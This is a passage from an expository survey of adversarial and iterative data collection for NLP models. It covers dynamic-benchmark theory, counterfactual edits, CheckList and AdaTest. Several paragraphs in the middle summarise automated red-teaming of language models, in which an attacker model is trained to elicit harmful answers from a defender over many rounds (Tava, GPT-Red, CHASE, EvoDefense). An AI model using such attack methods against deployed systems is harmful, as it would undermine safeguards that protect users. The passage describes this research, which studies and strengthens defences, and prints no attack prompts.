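After twenty rounds, the models from all three arms did about as well on both tests as the starting model. This matters as much as the crossover because it limits what the crossover means. The models got better at judging new hypotheses about passages they had already trained on, including hypotheses by people who weren't trying to fool a model, so they gained more than resistance to attack. But they showed no sign of improvement on new kinds of text or on the word-overlap trick that HANS was built to detect.

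The result on HANS is a little surprising, since the adversarial data had fewer artifacts. The starting model could already do NLI, and 11,000 more examples about ten passages may not have been enough to change what it had learned earlier. The narrow range of subjects could also explain the result on MNLI. Twenty rounds on thousands of passages might have helped more, but the study didn't test that.

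Adversarial data didn't hurt performance on the outside tests either. Kaushik and colleagues' models had done worse on most outside datasets after training on one round of successful attacks. The new result is compatible with the idea that more rounds remove the harm, but the standard arm didn't improve on the outside tests, so there was no gain for adversarial data to fall short of.

### Repeating the experiment with current models

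Nobody appears to have repeated the three-arm design with human writers and a current language model, and doing so would be harder now. In *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge*, Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber (2024) had people write questions to defeat such models and found that the writers sometimes resorted to questions that were ambiguous, subjective or confusing to humans as well. Over twenty rounds, the share of bad questions could grow as writers ran out of fair questions that the model would get wrong.

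Label checking would therefore matter even more. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) replaced part of a 10,000-example training set for GPT-4o-mini with SNLI examples that the model had got wrong. This didn't improve its accuracy on difficult outside tests, and when the researchers inspected 50 of the added examples, they disagreed with the label on 54%. Adding examples on which the model was uncertain raised accuracy from 59.6% to 61.1%, and only 24% of those had doubtful labels.

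The harmless null result might not repeat either. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini scored 64.8% on the difficult outside tests, which included ANLI. Fine-tuning on 10,000 ordinary SNLI examples raised its SNLI score from 85.0% to 92.5% but lowered its score on those tests to 59.6%. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell further, from 76.9% to 65.9%. A strong general model can lose more accuracy from training on a narrow dataset, so a modern version of the experiment would need to check whether adversarial data reduces that loss as well as whether it brings a gain.

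*Adversarial Arena*, from Amazon, is closer to the original because people competed over several rounds, though they built bots to attack and defend. Ten university teams produced 19,683 conversations about cybersecurity. Fine-tuning an open model on them improved its scores for writing secure code by 18% and 29% on two benchmarks from outside the contest. These gains don't show whether the same number of ordinary conversations would have worked as well.

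### Automated loops and diminishing returns

Running many rounds becomes practical when programs write the examples. *LoopTool* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) ran four rounds on an 8-billion-parameter model learning to call software tools. After each round, a larger model checked the smaller one's errors and wrote new examples that posed the same difficulty in a different setting. By the fourth round, these variants and the errors they were based on made up 65% of the training data.

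On a public test not written to fool the model, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 71.2%, 73.0% and 74.3% over the first three rounds, and the finished model scored 74.9%. A comparison model that kept training on the original data stopped improving by the second round and got worse after the third. This resembles the later part of Wallace and colleagues' result, but their standard arm received newly written examples in every round, while Zhang and colleagues' comparison model reused old ones. Part of the loop's advantage may therefore come simply from fresh data.

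Two smaller experiments help explain the gains. Without the check for wrong labels, the second round reached only 71.3%, so it would have added almost nothing to the first. Repeating the failed examples instead of writing variants gave 72.4%, compared with 73.0% for the full method. The finished model also improved on some unrelated tests, including coding (from 42.3% to 46.2%), but on those tests Zhang and colleagues compared it only with the untrained model.

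The gains per round shrank in this experiment, as they do in most others. *CHASE* (2026) describes three cycles of attacking and retraining a language model. The model was scored on how much harmful help it gave under five kinds of attack held out of training. The average score fell from 0.479 to 0.272, then 0.162, then 0.115, so each cycle removed roughly half as much as the one before. *EvoDefense* (2026) compares 1, 2, 5 and 10 rounds of adapting a defence. Most models gained the most from the second round and little after that. One model became easier to attack between rounds 2 and 5, when one method's success rate rose from 4.4% to 6.6%.

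An automated search can also miss the failures that matter. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (Yeo, Atanov and colleagues, 2024) searched for images that would fool a bird classifier. The classifier had only seen waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so it relied on the background. An unguided search fooled it with strange visual styles, but the classifier needed pictures of waterbirds on land. The search became more useful when the researchers also steered it towards the kind of image in the test. Attacks written on ten passages may have missed the failures that HANS tests for a similar reason.

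The studies that ran several rounds measure the value of repeated rounds, but not whether adversarial data is better than standard data, because none of them collected new standard data at the same pace. A model's performance could level off after three adversarial rounds and still be well above what it would have reached with standard data, or below it.

### Does retraining keep attackers inventive?

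The step in the argument that is easiest to test with machines is the claim that a changing target makes attackers change their methods. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a language model to get harmful answers out of another one over 24 iterations. In one run, the defending model was retrained after every second iteration, and in another it never changed. Tava measured how much of the attacker's original variety remained:

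ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

Here d_b(u) is the average distance in meaning between attacks written for the same harmful request b after u iterations, and the sums run over all test requests. A value of 1 means the attacks are as varied as they were at the start.

Retraining the model delayed the attacker's loss of variety but did not prevent it. After 12 iterations, the attacker facing the retrained model had kept 89% of its variety, compared with 50% for the one facing the fixed model, which agrees with Wallace and colleagues. But after 24 iterations the figures were 55% and 52%, and in the run with retraining, more than four-fifths of the attacks began with the same four words.

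One reason may be that the old attacks kept working. Near the end, 57% to 65% of attacks still succeeded against the retrained model, which had received only about a dozen small training steps per update. The attacker was rewarded only for success, so nothing pushed it to try anything else. Human workers may also vary their attacks because they get bored or because new people join, and neither applies to a single program. Tava ran each version only once, and early results varied a lot between runs, so the size of the delay is uncertain.

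A stronger defence and more than one target seem to help. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and several defending models together at OpenAI, on a far larger scale. In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding varied defenders pushed it to look for each one's particular weaknesses. Defenders also became more robust when the attacker kept learning than when it stayed fixed. Their robustness to attack extended to kinds of task left out of training, which is a wider benefit than any the ten-passage study found, though still limited to resisting attacks.

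## A mathematical model of repeated rounds

Gains per round shrank in most of these experiments, but an experiment with one task and one group of attackers can't show whether gains have to shrink. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) proves that three rounds can sharply cut a fairly accurate model's error, and that in the worst case further rounds may add little.

### The learner, the annotators and the mix

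The theory deals with whole probability distributions instead of samples, so nobody in it ever runs short of examples. It has these parts:

- D is the target, the distribution of all the inputs that matter to the developer. D_0 is the data available at the start.
- f is the true classifier, which gives every input its correct label.
- h_t is the classifier that developers build in round t, counting from zero. Its risk on a distribution P, written R_P(h_t), is the probability that it mislabels a random input from P.
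- E_t is the error set of h_t, meaning all the inputs it gets wrong.
- e is the learner's error. Given any distribution, developers can find a classifier whose risk on it is at most e above the lowest possible.

In each round, developers train h_t on the current mix of data, D_t. Annotators then return the model's failures, which are random inputs from the part of D that lies inside E_t. The next mix gives equal weight to D_0 and to each model's failures so far. The second model trains on half starting data and half failures, and by the twentieth model the starting data is 5% of the mix.

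These annotators are much better than real ones. They find every kind of failure in proportion to how common it is in the target, and at first they make no labeling mistakes. Shirali and colleagues point out that this strengthens their negative results, because real annotators would face the same obstacles and more. It also makes the positive results harder to rely on.

They assume at first that developers could in principle build f itself, so the lowest possible risk is zero. The highest error rate a new model can have on its own training mix is e, and the goal is to get well below e on the target. A classifier that is right 95% of the time can still be poor if the other 5% contains the cases that matter most.

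### A perfect learner needs only three models

Suppose e is zero. The first model, h_0, may still make mistakes on the target, because the starting data may lack some kinds of input. The annotators find these mistakes and add them to the mix. The second model makes no errors on its mix, so it gets all of h_0's failures right, and any errors of its own must lie elsewhere. The third model gets the failures of both earlier models right. No two models share an error:

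E_0 ∩ E_1 = E_0 ∩ E_2 = E_1 ∩ E_2 = ∅

A majority vote of three models is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong about the same input. That never happens here, so the vote is always right.

Since the error sets don't overlap, their probabilities add up to at most 1, and no more than ten models can have an error above 10%. Any one model, including the newest, could be among those ten. But a developer who ran 200 rounds and picked a model at random would have at least a 95% chance of getting one with an error of 10% or less.

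### What three rounds guarantee with an imperfect learner

Now suppose e is greater than zero. The second model's error, averaged over the two halves of its mix, is at most e, so its error on either half could be as high as 2e if it made no errors on the other. Likewise, the third model's error on any one of its three parts could be as high as 3e.

The probability that two models both err is the probability that the first one errs, multiplied by the share of its errors that the second one repeats. If the starting data matches the target exactly, this gives:

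- at most e × 2e = 2e² for h_0 and h_1
- at most e × 3e = 3e² for h_0 and h_2
- at most 2e × 3e = 6e² for h_1 and h_2

The vote's error is at most the sum of these, 11e². When the starting data differs from the target, the bound becomes

R_D(vote) ≤ 11e² + 8ed

where d is the distance between D_0 and D. To find it, compare how often two classifiers disagree on D_0 with how often they disagree on D, and take the largest difference for any pair. If d is no bigger than about e, the whole bound is of order e².

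With e = 0.1, the published bound of 11e² is 0.11, slightly worse than a single model's error. For a better learner, with e = 0.01, the bound is 0.0011, about a ninth of a single model's error. The constant 11 is larger than it needs to be, because h_1 can't get 2e of both halves wrong at once. In the worst case, h_1 repeats none of h_0's errors but gets 2e of the target wrong, and h_2 repeats a fraction 3e of those errors. That lowers the bound for matching data to 6e², or 0.06 for e = 0.1.

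The guaranteed gain can be much larger when the starting data matches the target poorly. With e = 0.01 and d = 0.2, a single model could get 21% of the target wrong, while the bound for the vote is 0.0011 + 0.016, or about 1.7%. This gain depends on annotators searching the whole target, including the parts missing from the starting data, which real annotators may overlook.

### How an error can survive every round

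Shirali and colleagues then proved that, for any number of rounds above two and any weights in the mix or the vote, there are targets and permitted sequences of models for which the vote's error is at least e²/8. With e = 0.1, that is 0.00125, or one input in 800.

The proof constructs such a sequence. For e = 0.1, suppose there are 800 equally likely inputs and each of the first twenty models gets 20 of them wrong. One of the 20 is the same for every model, and the other 19 are unique to that model. Each model then has an error of 2.5% on the starting data and 5% on the failures of any earlier model, because it repeats only one of those 20 errors. Its error on any mix of the starting data and earlier failures is at most 5%, so a learner with an error of up to 10% could produce all twenty models. All twenty get the shared input wrong, so any vote among them does too.

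The annotators report the shared input in every round, but always with 19 other failures, so it never makes up more than 5% of the mix and the learner can keep getting it wrong.

From the 21st model on, old errors can return as well. The mix now has 21 equal parts. Suppose the new model is an exact copy of h_0. It gets all of h_0's failures wrong, 5% of each of the other 19 sets of failures, and 2.5% of the starting data. Its error on the mix is

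(1 + 19 × 0.05 + 0.025) / 21 ≈ 0.094

which is still under 10%. Shirali and colleagues describe this as a form of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of something a model had learned when it trains on something new. Each new set of failures shrinks the share of the older ones, until the learner can get an entire set wrong again.

Performance on ordinary inputs can worsen in the same way. Developers train h_t on t + 1 equal parts, one of which is the starting data, so the model's error on the starting data could be as high as (t + 1)e. With e = 0.1, this bound guarantees nothing about the tenth model's performance on ordinary data. A developer could prevent this by giving the starting data a larger fixed share, but the failures would then have less influence.

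The guarantee for three rounds and the limit for any number of rounds are both of order e², so Shirali and colleagues see no provable benefit in further rounds. But the constants differ by a factor of 88. At e = 0.01, the guarantee is 1,100 errors per million inputs and the limit is 12.5. Later rounds could therefore greatly reduce errors without contradicting either theorem.

### Simulations with images and sentences

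The limit shows only that bad sequences are possible. To see whether they occur in practice, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and on 50,000 examples from SNLI. They trained a small network on each dataset and kept only the items it labeled correctly, so that a network of the same design could in principle get them all right. In each run, they trained a series of new networks, giving more weight to the items that earlier networks had got wrong. The runs differed mainly in the networks' random starting points.

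The vote's average error levelled off above zero in both the 100 runs on CIFAR-10 and the 50 on SNLI. Shirali and colleagues found that the spread between runs hardly changed from round to round, and inferred that good runs stay good and bad runs stay bad. Their own figures give this little support, since the correlation between the vote's error at round 4 and its error at round 25 was only 0.18 on CIFAR-10.

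A run's resemblance to the sequence in the proof was a better predictor of its final error. Among items that two models both got wrong, the measure of resemblance is the share that the vote also got wrong. This share is 100% in the proof's sequence. Its value early in a run had a correlation of 0.46 with the final error on CIFAR-10 and 0.68 on SNLI. Part of this correlation may be automatic, since a vote that makes more errors will tend to miss more of the items that both models got wrong.

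The simulations are reasonable evidence that shared errors can persist, but the networks were tiny, with about 40,000 and 120,000 adjustable parameters. The simulations also reused a fixed set of items, whereas human attackers write new ones. And they didn't include a comparison with ordinary data collection, which a process can outperform without reaching zero error.

### Why twenty rounds could still help

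Shirali and colleagues present their theory as a causal explanation of the bottlenecks in experiments with people. It doesn't explain the twenty-round experiment, where adversarial data took the lead only after round four, but it is compatible with that result because a worst-case limit allows some sequences to keep improving. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* states more cautiously that progress "can stall after a few iterations".

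The limit also applies to a vote among all the models, while Wallace and colleagues scored one network at a time, each fine-tuned on all the data so far. Their final RoBERTa network, trained on the data from the retrained-model arm, had an error of 15.6%. If this is a rough stand-in for e, the limit is 0.156²/8, or about 0.3%. People got 6.8% of the same test wrong, so the network's error was far too high for the limit to matter.

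The theory also assumes that each round supplies unlimited data about every failure. Wallace and colleagues collected at most 550 hypotheses per round, so their later rounds could help just by adding examples. There was also plenty left to learn, since ALBERT, the other model they tested, started at 69.1% and gained nearly 17 points from that arm's data. They stopped at round 20 because validation scores were beginning to level off. That could be the kind of stalling the theory describes, or they may have been running out of new hypotheses to write about the ten passages.

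### Designs that forget less

Shirali and colleagues also analysed a nested design with nine rounds of model building. The first three models vote as before, and annotators look for failures of that vote. A second group of three models starts with a mix of these failures and the starting data. The third group starts with the failures of both earlier votes. The final output is a vote among the three groups' results.

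For matching data, the error of this final vote is at most 543e³, and in the worst case it is at least e³/2. The table compares the designs in errors per million inputs.

| | e = 0.1 | e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, highest possible error | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Vote after three rounds, published guarantee | 110,000 | 1,100 |
| Vote after any number of rounds, worst-case limit | 1,250 | 12.5 |
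| Nested design, published guarantee | 543,000 | 543 |
| Nested design, worst-case limit | 500 | 0.5 |

The nested guarantee is useless at e = 0.1 and improves on the three-round guarantee only when e is below about 2%. The second layer reduces the error to order e³, rather than the e⁴ that squaring it again would give, because the models in a later group can all repeat the same small share of an earlier vote's failures. Those failures are of order e² and the repeated share is of order e, so the overlap is of order e³.

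The groups also have to work one after another, because separate teams might find the same failures. A third layer would take 27 rounds, more than any experiment with people had run when Shirali and colleagues wrote their paper.

Another option is boosting, a family of methods that combine many weak classifiers, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. The best-known version, AdaBoost, increases the weight of an input every time a classifier gets it wrong. In the 800-input example, the shared input would soon carry so much weight that the learner had to get it right. Shirali and colleagues show that the error of such a combination after t rounds is at most

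exp(−(1 − 2e)² t / 2)

With e = 0.1, this is about 0.00007 after 30 rounds, well below the limit of 0.00125. But developers would have to reweight every possible input, including those the current model gets right, and annotators who look only for failures can't supply that information. A variant that needs only failures and near-failures also converges, but too slowly for the guarantee to be useful when there are very many possible inputs, as there are in language.

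Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, prevent forgetting by asking for more than a failure. Participants submit a group of inputs that the current model handles badly, together with a model that does better on that group. If a test on held-out data confirms the improvement, the system uses the new model for that group and the old one for everything else. Overall error falls by

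μ × Δ

where μ is the group's share of all inputs and Δ is the reduction in its error rate. If a group makes up 10% of inputs and its error falls from 30% to 10%, overall error falls by 2 percentage points. Since error can't go below zero, the process has to end. A system that starts with 20% error and accepts only repairs worth at least 1 point can accept no more than 20.

A new repair could still make predictions worse for an overlapping group that was repaired earlier. As *Diversified Ensembling* (2024) explains, the system records the best earlier model for each group and switches the group back to that model if a later update makes its predictions worse. A repaired group therefore stays repaired, apart from small measurement errors.

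The method requires that somebody build the better model and that the held-out data represent the target. Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that it can't correct problems caused by collecting the wrong data, which human attackers are often trying to expose. The held-out set must also remain reliable over many submissions. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that if a reused test scores a fixed number of criteria, its necessary size can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of submissions, but with many criteria it grows with the square root of that number.

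### Why wrong labels take over

So far, every label has been correct. Suppose instead that a share δ of the target has random labels, for instance because the annotators disagree about it, and that there are two possible labels. Any classifier will get half of those inputs wrong. The first model's failures then consist of δ/2 from the randomly labeled part and at most e from the rest, so the random part's share of the failures is at least

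(δ/2) / (δ/2 + e)

With δ = 0.1 and e = 0.01, this is 0.05/0.06, or 83%. Half of the next training mix is starting data, 10% of which has random labels, and the other half is failures, 83% of which have random labels. One round therefore raises the share of random labels from 10% to 47%, and a second round raises it to at least 51%.

A more accurate learner makes the problem worse, because it leaves fewer genuine failures to find. Shirali and colleagues prove that random labels remain a substantial share of the mix for a number of rounds proportional to δ/e. During those rounds, the models train less on correctly labeled inputs and may do worse on them.

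In real projects, other people check the labels, a step the theory leaves out. Checking reduces δ, but even if only 1% of labels were random, they would make up at least a third of the first model's failures when e = 0.01. This may partly explain why so many of the GPT-4o-mini errors that Stacey and colleagues selected for training had doubtful labels.

### When hard examples help

*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) later examined how the value of hard examples depends on the quality and amount of data. It analysed a simple classifier that separates two classes with a straight boundary, where hard examples are those close to the boundary. The paper proved that when data is plentiful and a reliable filter decides what to keep, keeping the hardest examples is best if the labels are accurate, while keeping the easiest is best if the labels are poor. An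 imperfect labeler draws the boundary in slightly the wrong place, so its mistakes are concentrated near the boundary.

In their simulations, discarding easy examples lowered the error only when data was abundant and the labels were accurate. Otherwise, keeping every example worked best. This loosely resembles the early lead of standard data in the twenty-round experiment, but the two comparisons aren't equivalent because filtering shrinks the dataset, whereas Wallace and colleagues collected equal numbers of hypotheses.

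Dohmatob and colleagues use the theory to interpret other teams' results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. A language model fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully selected examples scored 56.7% on the 2024 questions, compared with 50.2% for one fine-tuned on 114,000. But more data helped on the hardest questions, where scores were 28.4% with 1,000 examples and 64.9% with a million. Their explanation is that the original model could already answer most of the questions and needed only refinement on those, but was still weak on the hardest ones.

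Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) studied a process closer to repeated rounds in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*. Whenever an image classifier stopped improving, a second model generated new images about which the classifier was uncertain. On ImageNet-1k, a standard test with 1,000 classes, this method outperformed earlier ones while using an eighth as many generated images. Their mathematical analysis, which again assumes a simple classifier and correct labels, also finds that hard examples reduce the amount of data needed. But because the method targets uncertainty, it could miss the confident errors that people found in Beat the Machine.

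With language models, the timing of hard examples seems to matter. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) compares three ways of training on reasoning problems of increasing depth. Judging by the fitted growth rates, doubling the depth multiplied the training needed by about 2.5 when problems became harder gradually, 3.2 when all depths were mixed from the start, and 5.1 when the model saw only the hardest problems. *DRIVE* (2025) reports that adding 109 hard programming problems did improve results on every benchmark when they were added in a second stage, after broader training. Some were still too hard to learn from, and even 60 training steps on a single one of these didn't bring the model to a satisfactory level.

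## Written tests and targeted repairs: CheckList and AdaTest

The annotators in Shirali and colleagues' theory search every part of a task for a model's failures. Real testers try whatever occurs to them, so several people can attack a model for hours without checking whether it can correctly interpret, say, the order of events. Software engineers reduce this risk by listing what a program must do and writing small tests for each item. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted this practice to language models in a method and tool called CheckList.

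### One test of each type

A CheckList tester fills in a grid. The rows are abilities, such as vocabulary, negation, handling typos and working out who did what to whom. The columns are three types of test. The examples below are for sentiment analysis of messages about airlines and similar services, and the results are for Google's commercial model in late 2019.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. To test negation, the tester writes the template "I (negation) (positive verb) the (thing)" and lists words for each gap. Four negations, five verbs and ten things would give 200 sentences like "I didn't love the food", all of them negative. Google's model got 76.4% of such sentences wrong.

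An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the output. For example, the tester takes a real tweet asking an airline to fly to Cuba and changes "Cuba" to "Canada". The model fails if its label changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1. It failed in 20.8% of cases when the tester switched locations.

A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, the tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet, and the model fails if its sentiment score rises by more than 0.1. Adding negative phrases like this produced a failure 34.6% of the time.

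Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs of the same model, so the tweets don't need labels. Sentences generated from a template don't need to be labeled one by one either, because the template determines the correct answer.

Breaking results down this way reveals weaknesses that don't show up in an average. A BERT model trained on film reviews correctly classified 91.5% of the ordinary reviews that contained negation, but it failed on 74% of sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." Passing a test is only weak evidence that a model works well. The commercial models all treated "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this doesn't make them fair.

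### Does the grid help people find bugs?

Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's sentiment model, which had already been through many cycles of testing and repair. The team thought of about 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs they hadn't known about. One of their ideas was to test sentiment expressed in hashtags, such as "#IHateYou". The researchers helped with the programming, and they did not compare the session with five hours of the team's usual testing.

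A second study compared three ways of testing a BERT model that judged whether two questions were duplicates. Eighteen people with experience in natural language processing spent two hours testing it. Six worked without guidance, six received the list of abilities, and six received the list and the template tool. The table gives each group's averages per person.

| | No guidance | List of abilities | List and templates |
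|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the benefit seems to come from the list. Testers who had it found 3.3 more bugs on average. Adding templates gave them 40 times as many examples but only 0.7 more bugs, a difference that could easily be chance with six people per group. The testers rated the bugs themselves, but a new rater gave nearly the same totals.

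### Small edits that change the right answer

Template sentences are plain and repetitive. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, started from existing test items instead. They had experts, in most cases the dataset's creators, edit each item slightly, usually so that the right answer changed. The edited versions of an item form its contrast set. In one example, the original sentence said that Colonel Collins followed a normal progression "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of the two events.

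Their main measure, consistency, is the share of items for which a model is right about the original and every edited version. If each item has one edit with the opposite label, and a model always gives the same answer to both versions, its accuracy over all the sentences is 50% but its consistency is 0%.

Models did worse on the edits in all ten datasets the team tried. BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, with a consistency of 77.8%. The largest decline was on DROP, a question-answering dataset with many numbers, where F1 fell from 79.9 to 54.2. A grammar parser got both versions right only 17.3% of the time on pairs such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders" and "They demanded talks with great urgency". The last phrase belongs to "talks" in the first sentence and to "demanded" in the second. The researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets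 and lost between 0.4 and 6.8 points, so the edits weren't much harder for humans.

The editors didn't try to fool a particular model, because Gardner and colleagues didn't want the tests to reflect one model's quirks. Most edits took one to three minutes each. At that rate, 1,000 edits take about 17 to 50 hours.

### Training on edited examples

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) used similar edits as training data. They paid online workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while changing as little as possible. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

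Researchers call such edited examples counterfactual data and hope they remove accidental clues. If reviews of horror films tend to be negative, a model may treat "horror" as a sign of a negative review. Workers leave the word in place when they make the review positive, so it then appears equally often with both labels and no longer helps the model predict the label.

The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent after training on 3,400 reviews.

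| Test | All ordinary reviews | Half ordinary, half edited |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary film reviews | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| Edited film reviews | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Tweets | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3 | 89.4 |

The last three rows matter most because nobody had edited those texts. The model gained three to five points on each and lost less than two points on ordinary film reviews.

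Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found no such gain for natural language inference (NLI). RoBERTa trained on the 8,300 SNLI examples that Kaushik's team had assembled (1,700 originals and the rest edits) did no better on MNLI than RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals helped, but so would adding the same number of ordinary examples. On a stress test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, the model trained with the edits did worse than the one trained on the 1,700 originals alone.

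These findings don't directly contradict each other, because Kaushik and colleagues tested their sentiment models on other sources but tested their NLI models only on SNLI and edited versions of it. Why the edits helped in one task and not the other still needs explaining.

### Why the edits sometimes fail

One likely reason is that the edited dataset is less varied, since an edit repeats most of the original. Huang and colleagues counted 42,500 distinct four-word sequences in it, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary dataset.

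Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, showed that making too few kinds of edit can do harm. Suppose the premise describes two children eating pizza, and a worker changes the hypothesis from "The two children are eating something" to "The two children are drinking something". The verb now separates the two labels, but "two" appears with both, so the number looks irrelevant even though it is a valid clue. A model can learn to rely on verbs and ignore numbers, and then miss the contradiction in "The three children are eating something".

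They also proved a version of this for a simple linear model. Let s be the share of the valid signal carried by the features that people edit. When a misleading clue is as strong in training as all the valid ones together, training on the edits is worse than ordinary training if

s < (1 + √13) / 6 ≈ 0.77

So in this model, workers who edit features carrying half of the valid signal do more harm than good.

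Experiments with RoBERTa gave a similar result. After training on edits that only inserted words, it scored higher on new insertions than after ordinary training (79.3% against 74.9%), but lower on edits involving negation (55.0% against 69.3%). Accuracy on MNLI rose as Joshi and He included more kinds of edit in a training set of fixed size. The edits also strengthened an artifact already present in the original SNLI examples, the association between negation and contradiction, which probably explains the bad result on the negation stress test.

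The amount of data and the strength of the model matter too. Training on edited NLI examples gave better MNLI scores than training on ordinary ones only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. With the full edited set, BERT scored half a point higher than with ordinary data, but RoBERTa scored nearly four points lower. The sentiment results fit this pattern, since an older kind of network gained 16.8 points on Amazon reviews and BERT gained 5.1.

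Price can change the comparison. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, expressed the budget for a set of yes/no questions as

b = C × (1 + (c − 1)r)

where b is measured in the price of one new question, C is the number of original questions, c is the size of each group (an original and its edits), and r is the price of an edit relative to a new question. With a budget of 1,500, groups of four and edits at a third of the price, each group costs 2, so the budget buys 750 groups, or 3,000 questions instead of 1,500. At that price, edits trained better models, and they remained worthwhile up to a ratio of about 0.6. At equal prices, they were about as good as new questions on two of three tests. But the ratio of a third relied on a guess at what a new question costs, and Joshi and He cite a study of NLI in which edits cost about as much as new examples.

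Later work suggests using edits sparingly and making them less uniform. In *CREST* (2023), adding machine-made edits equal to 4% of a film-review dataset improved accuracy on every outside test, but accuracy began to fall when the share reached 85%. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to make looser edits, and in some settings training on these produced better sentiment models than training on minimal edits by people. Researchers now often prompt large language models for the edits. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), this generally made models more robust on one multilingual dataset, but the test used human-edited examples, so it doesn't show whether models also improve on ordinary text.

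### AdaTest: one repair through both loops

Writing tests by hand is slow, and repairing a model based on those tests can introduce new errors. In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) addressed both problems with AdaTest. It has a testing loop, in which a language model proposes tests and a person selects from them, and a debugging loop, in which developers retrain the model being tested and test it again.

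In AdaTest's main example, the tester starts with statements about identity that a sentiment model shouldn't label negative, such as "I am a black woman". Microsoft's model passes all of these tests. AdaTest puts about seven tests into a prompt for GPT-3, which writes dozens of similar ones. AdaTest then runs the new tests through the sentiment model and shows the tester those most likely to be failures.

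The tester keeps "I am a racial minority", which the model wrongly labeled negative, and rejects "I am tired of being silenced", which is negative. Some statements about immigration are borderline, so the tester puts them in a separate topic and asks for more. The next batch includes "I am an undocumented new hire", which the model also gets wrong. Each accepted test can go into the next prompt, so the suggestions move towards the model's weak points.

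To repair a RoBERTa sentiment model, Ribeiro and Lundberg fine-tuned it on the tests. The model stopped labeling neutral statements about immigration as negative, but it also labeled "I am against all deportations" and "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral, when the tester expected negative. It had apparently learned to label anything about immigration as neutral. A developer who reran only the original tests would have missed this problem. Ribeiro and Lundberg found it by running the testing loop again, and after they fine-tuned the model on the new failures as well, it labeled both kinds of statement correctly.

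### How many failures people found

Ten people with a background in machine learning tested a sentiment model and GPT-2, an early text generator, in eight-minute tasks. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. A participant found fewer failures with AdaTest only once, by a single test.

Another 24 people with no technical background looked for harmless political statements that Google's Perspective tool would flag as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with a faster version of the Dynabench interface. They always used AdaTest second, so practice may have helped. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could account for at most a 2.5-fold increase, which would leave at least a fourfold increase due to AdaTest.

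Half of these testers were progressive and half conservative, and each also wrote statements on behalf of the other side. Other people from the side each statement was meant to represent judged whether they might post it themselves. They approved statements written by their own side twice as often as statements written by people imitating their side. Developers therefore still need testers from the groups their model affects, even when a language model suggests tests.

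### Whether the repairs held

To test the repairs, Ribeiro and Lundberg fixed six weak topics in each of two RoBERTa models, one for sentiment and one for detecting duplicate questions. They compared AdaTest's examples, collected over about three or four rounds, with a similar number from CheckList templates. In both cases they mixed in an equal amount of the original training data so the model wouldn't forget it.

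AdaTest nearly always fixed the chosen topics, and some others, without breaking any that had worked before. The template examples often broke other topics, and so did AdaTest's own examples when the researchers stopped after one round. The further rounds therefore seem to matter more than where the examples come from. The table gives accuracy in percent after repairing all six topics.

| Test | Before repair | CheckList examples | AdaTest examples |
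|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions, ordinary test | 91.9 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| Duplicate questions, PAWS | 44.4 | 32.9 | 53.8 |
| Sentiment, ordinary test | 76.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| Sentiment, DynaSent round 1 | 62.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

AdaTest's repairs also improved results on data from other sources and lowered scores on the ordinary tests by at most a point. But PAWS and DynaSent were both designed to be difficult, and the repaired model still did barely better than chance on PAWS, which consists of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning.

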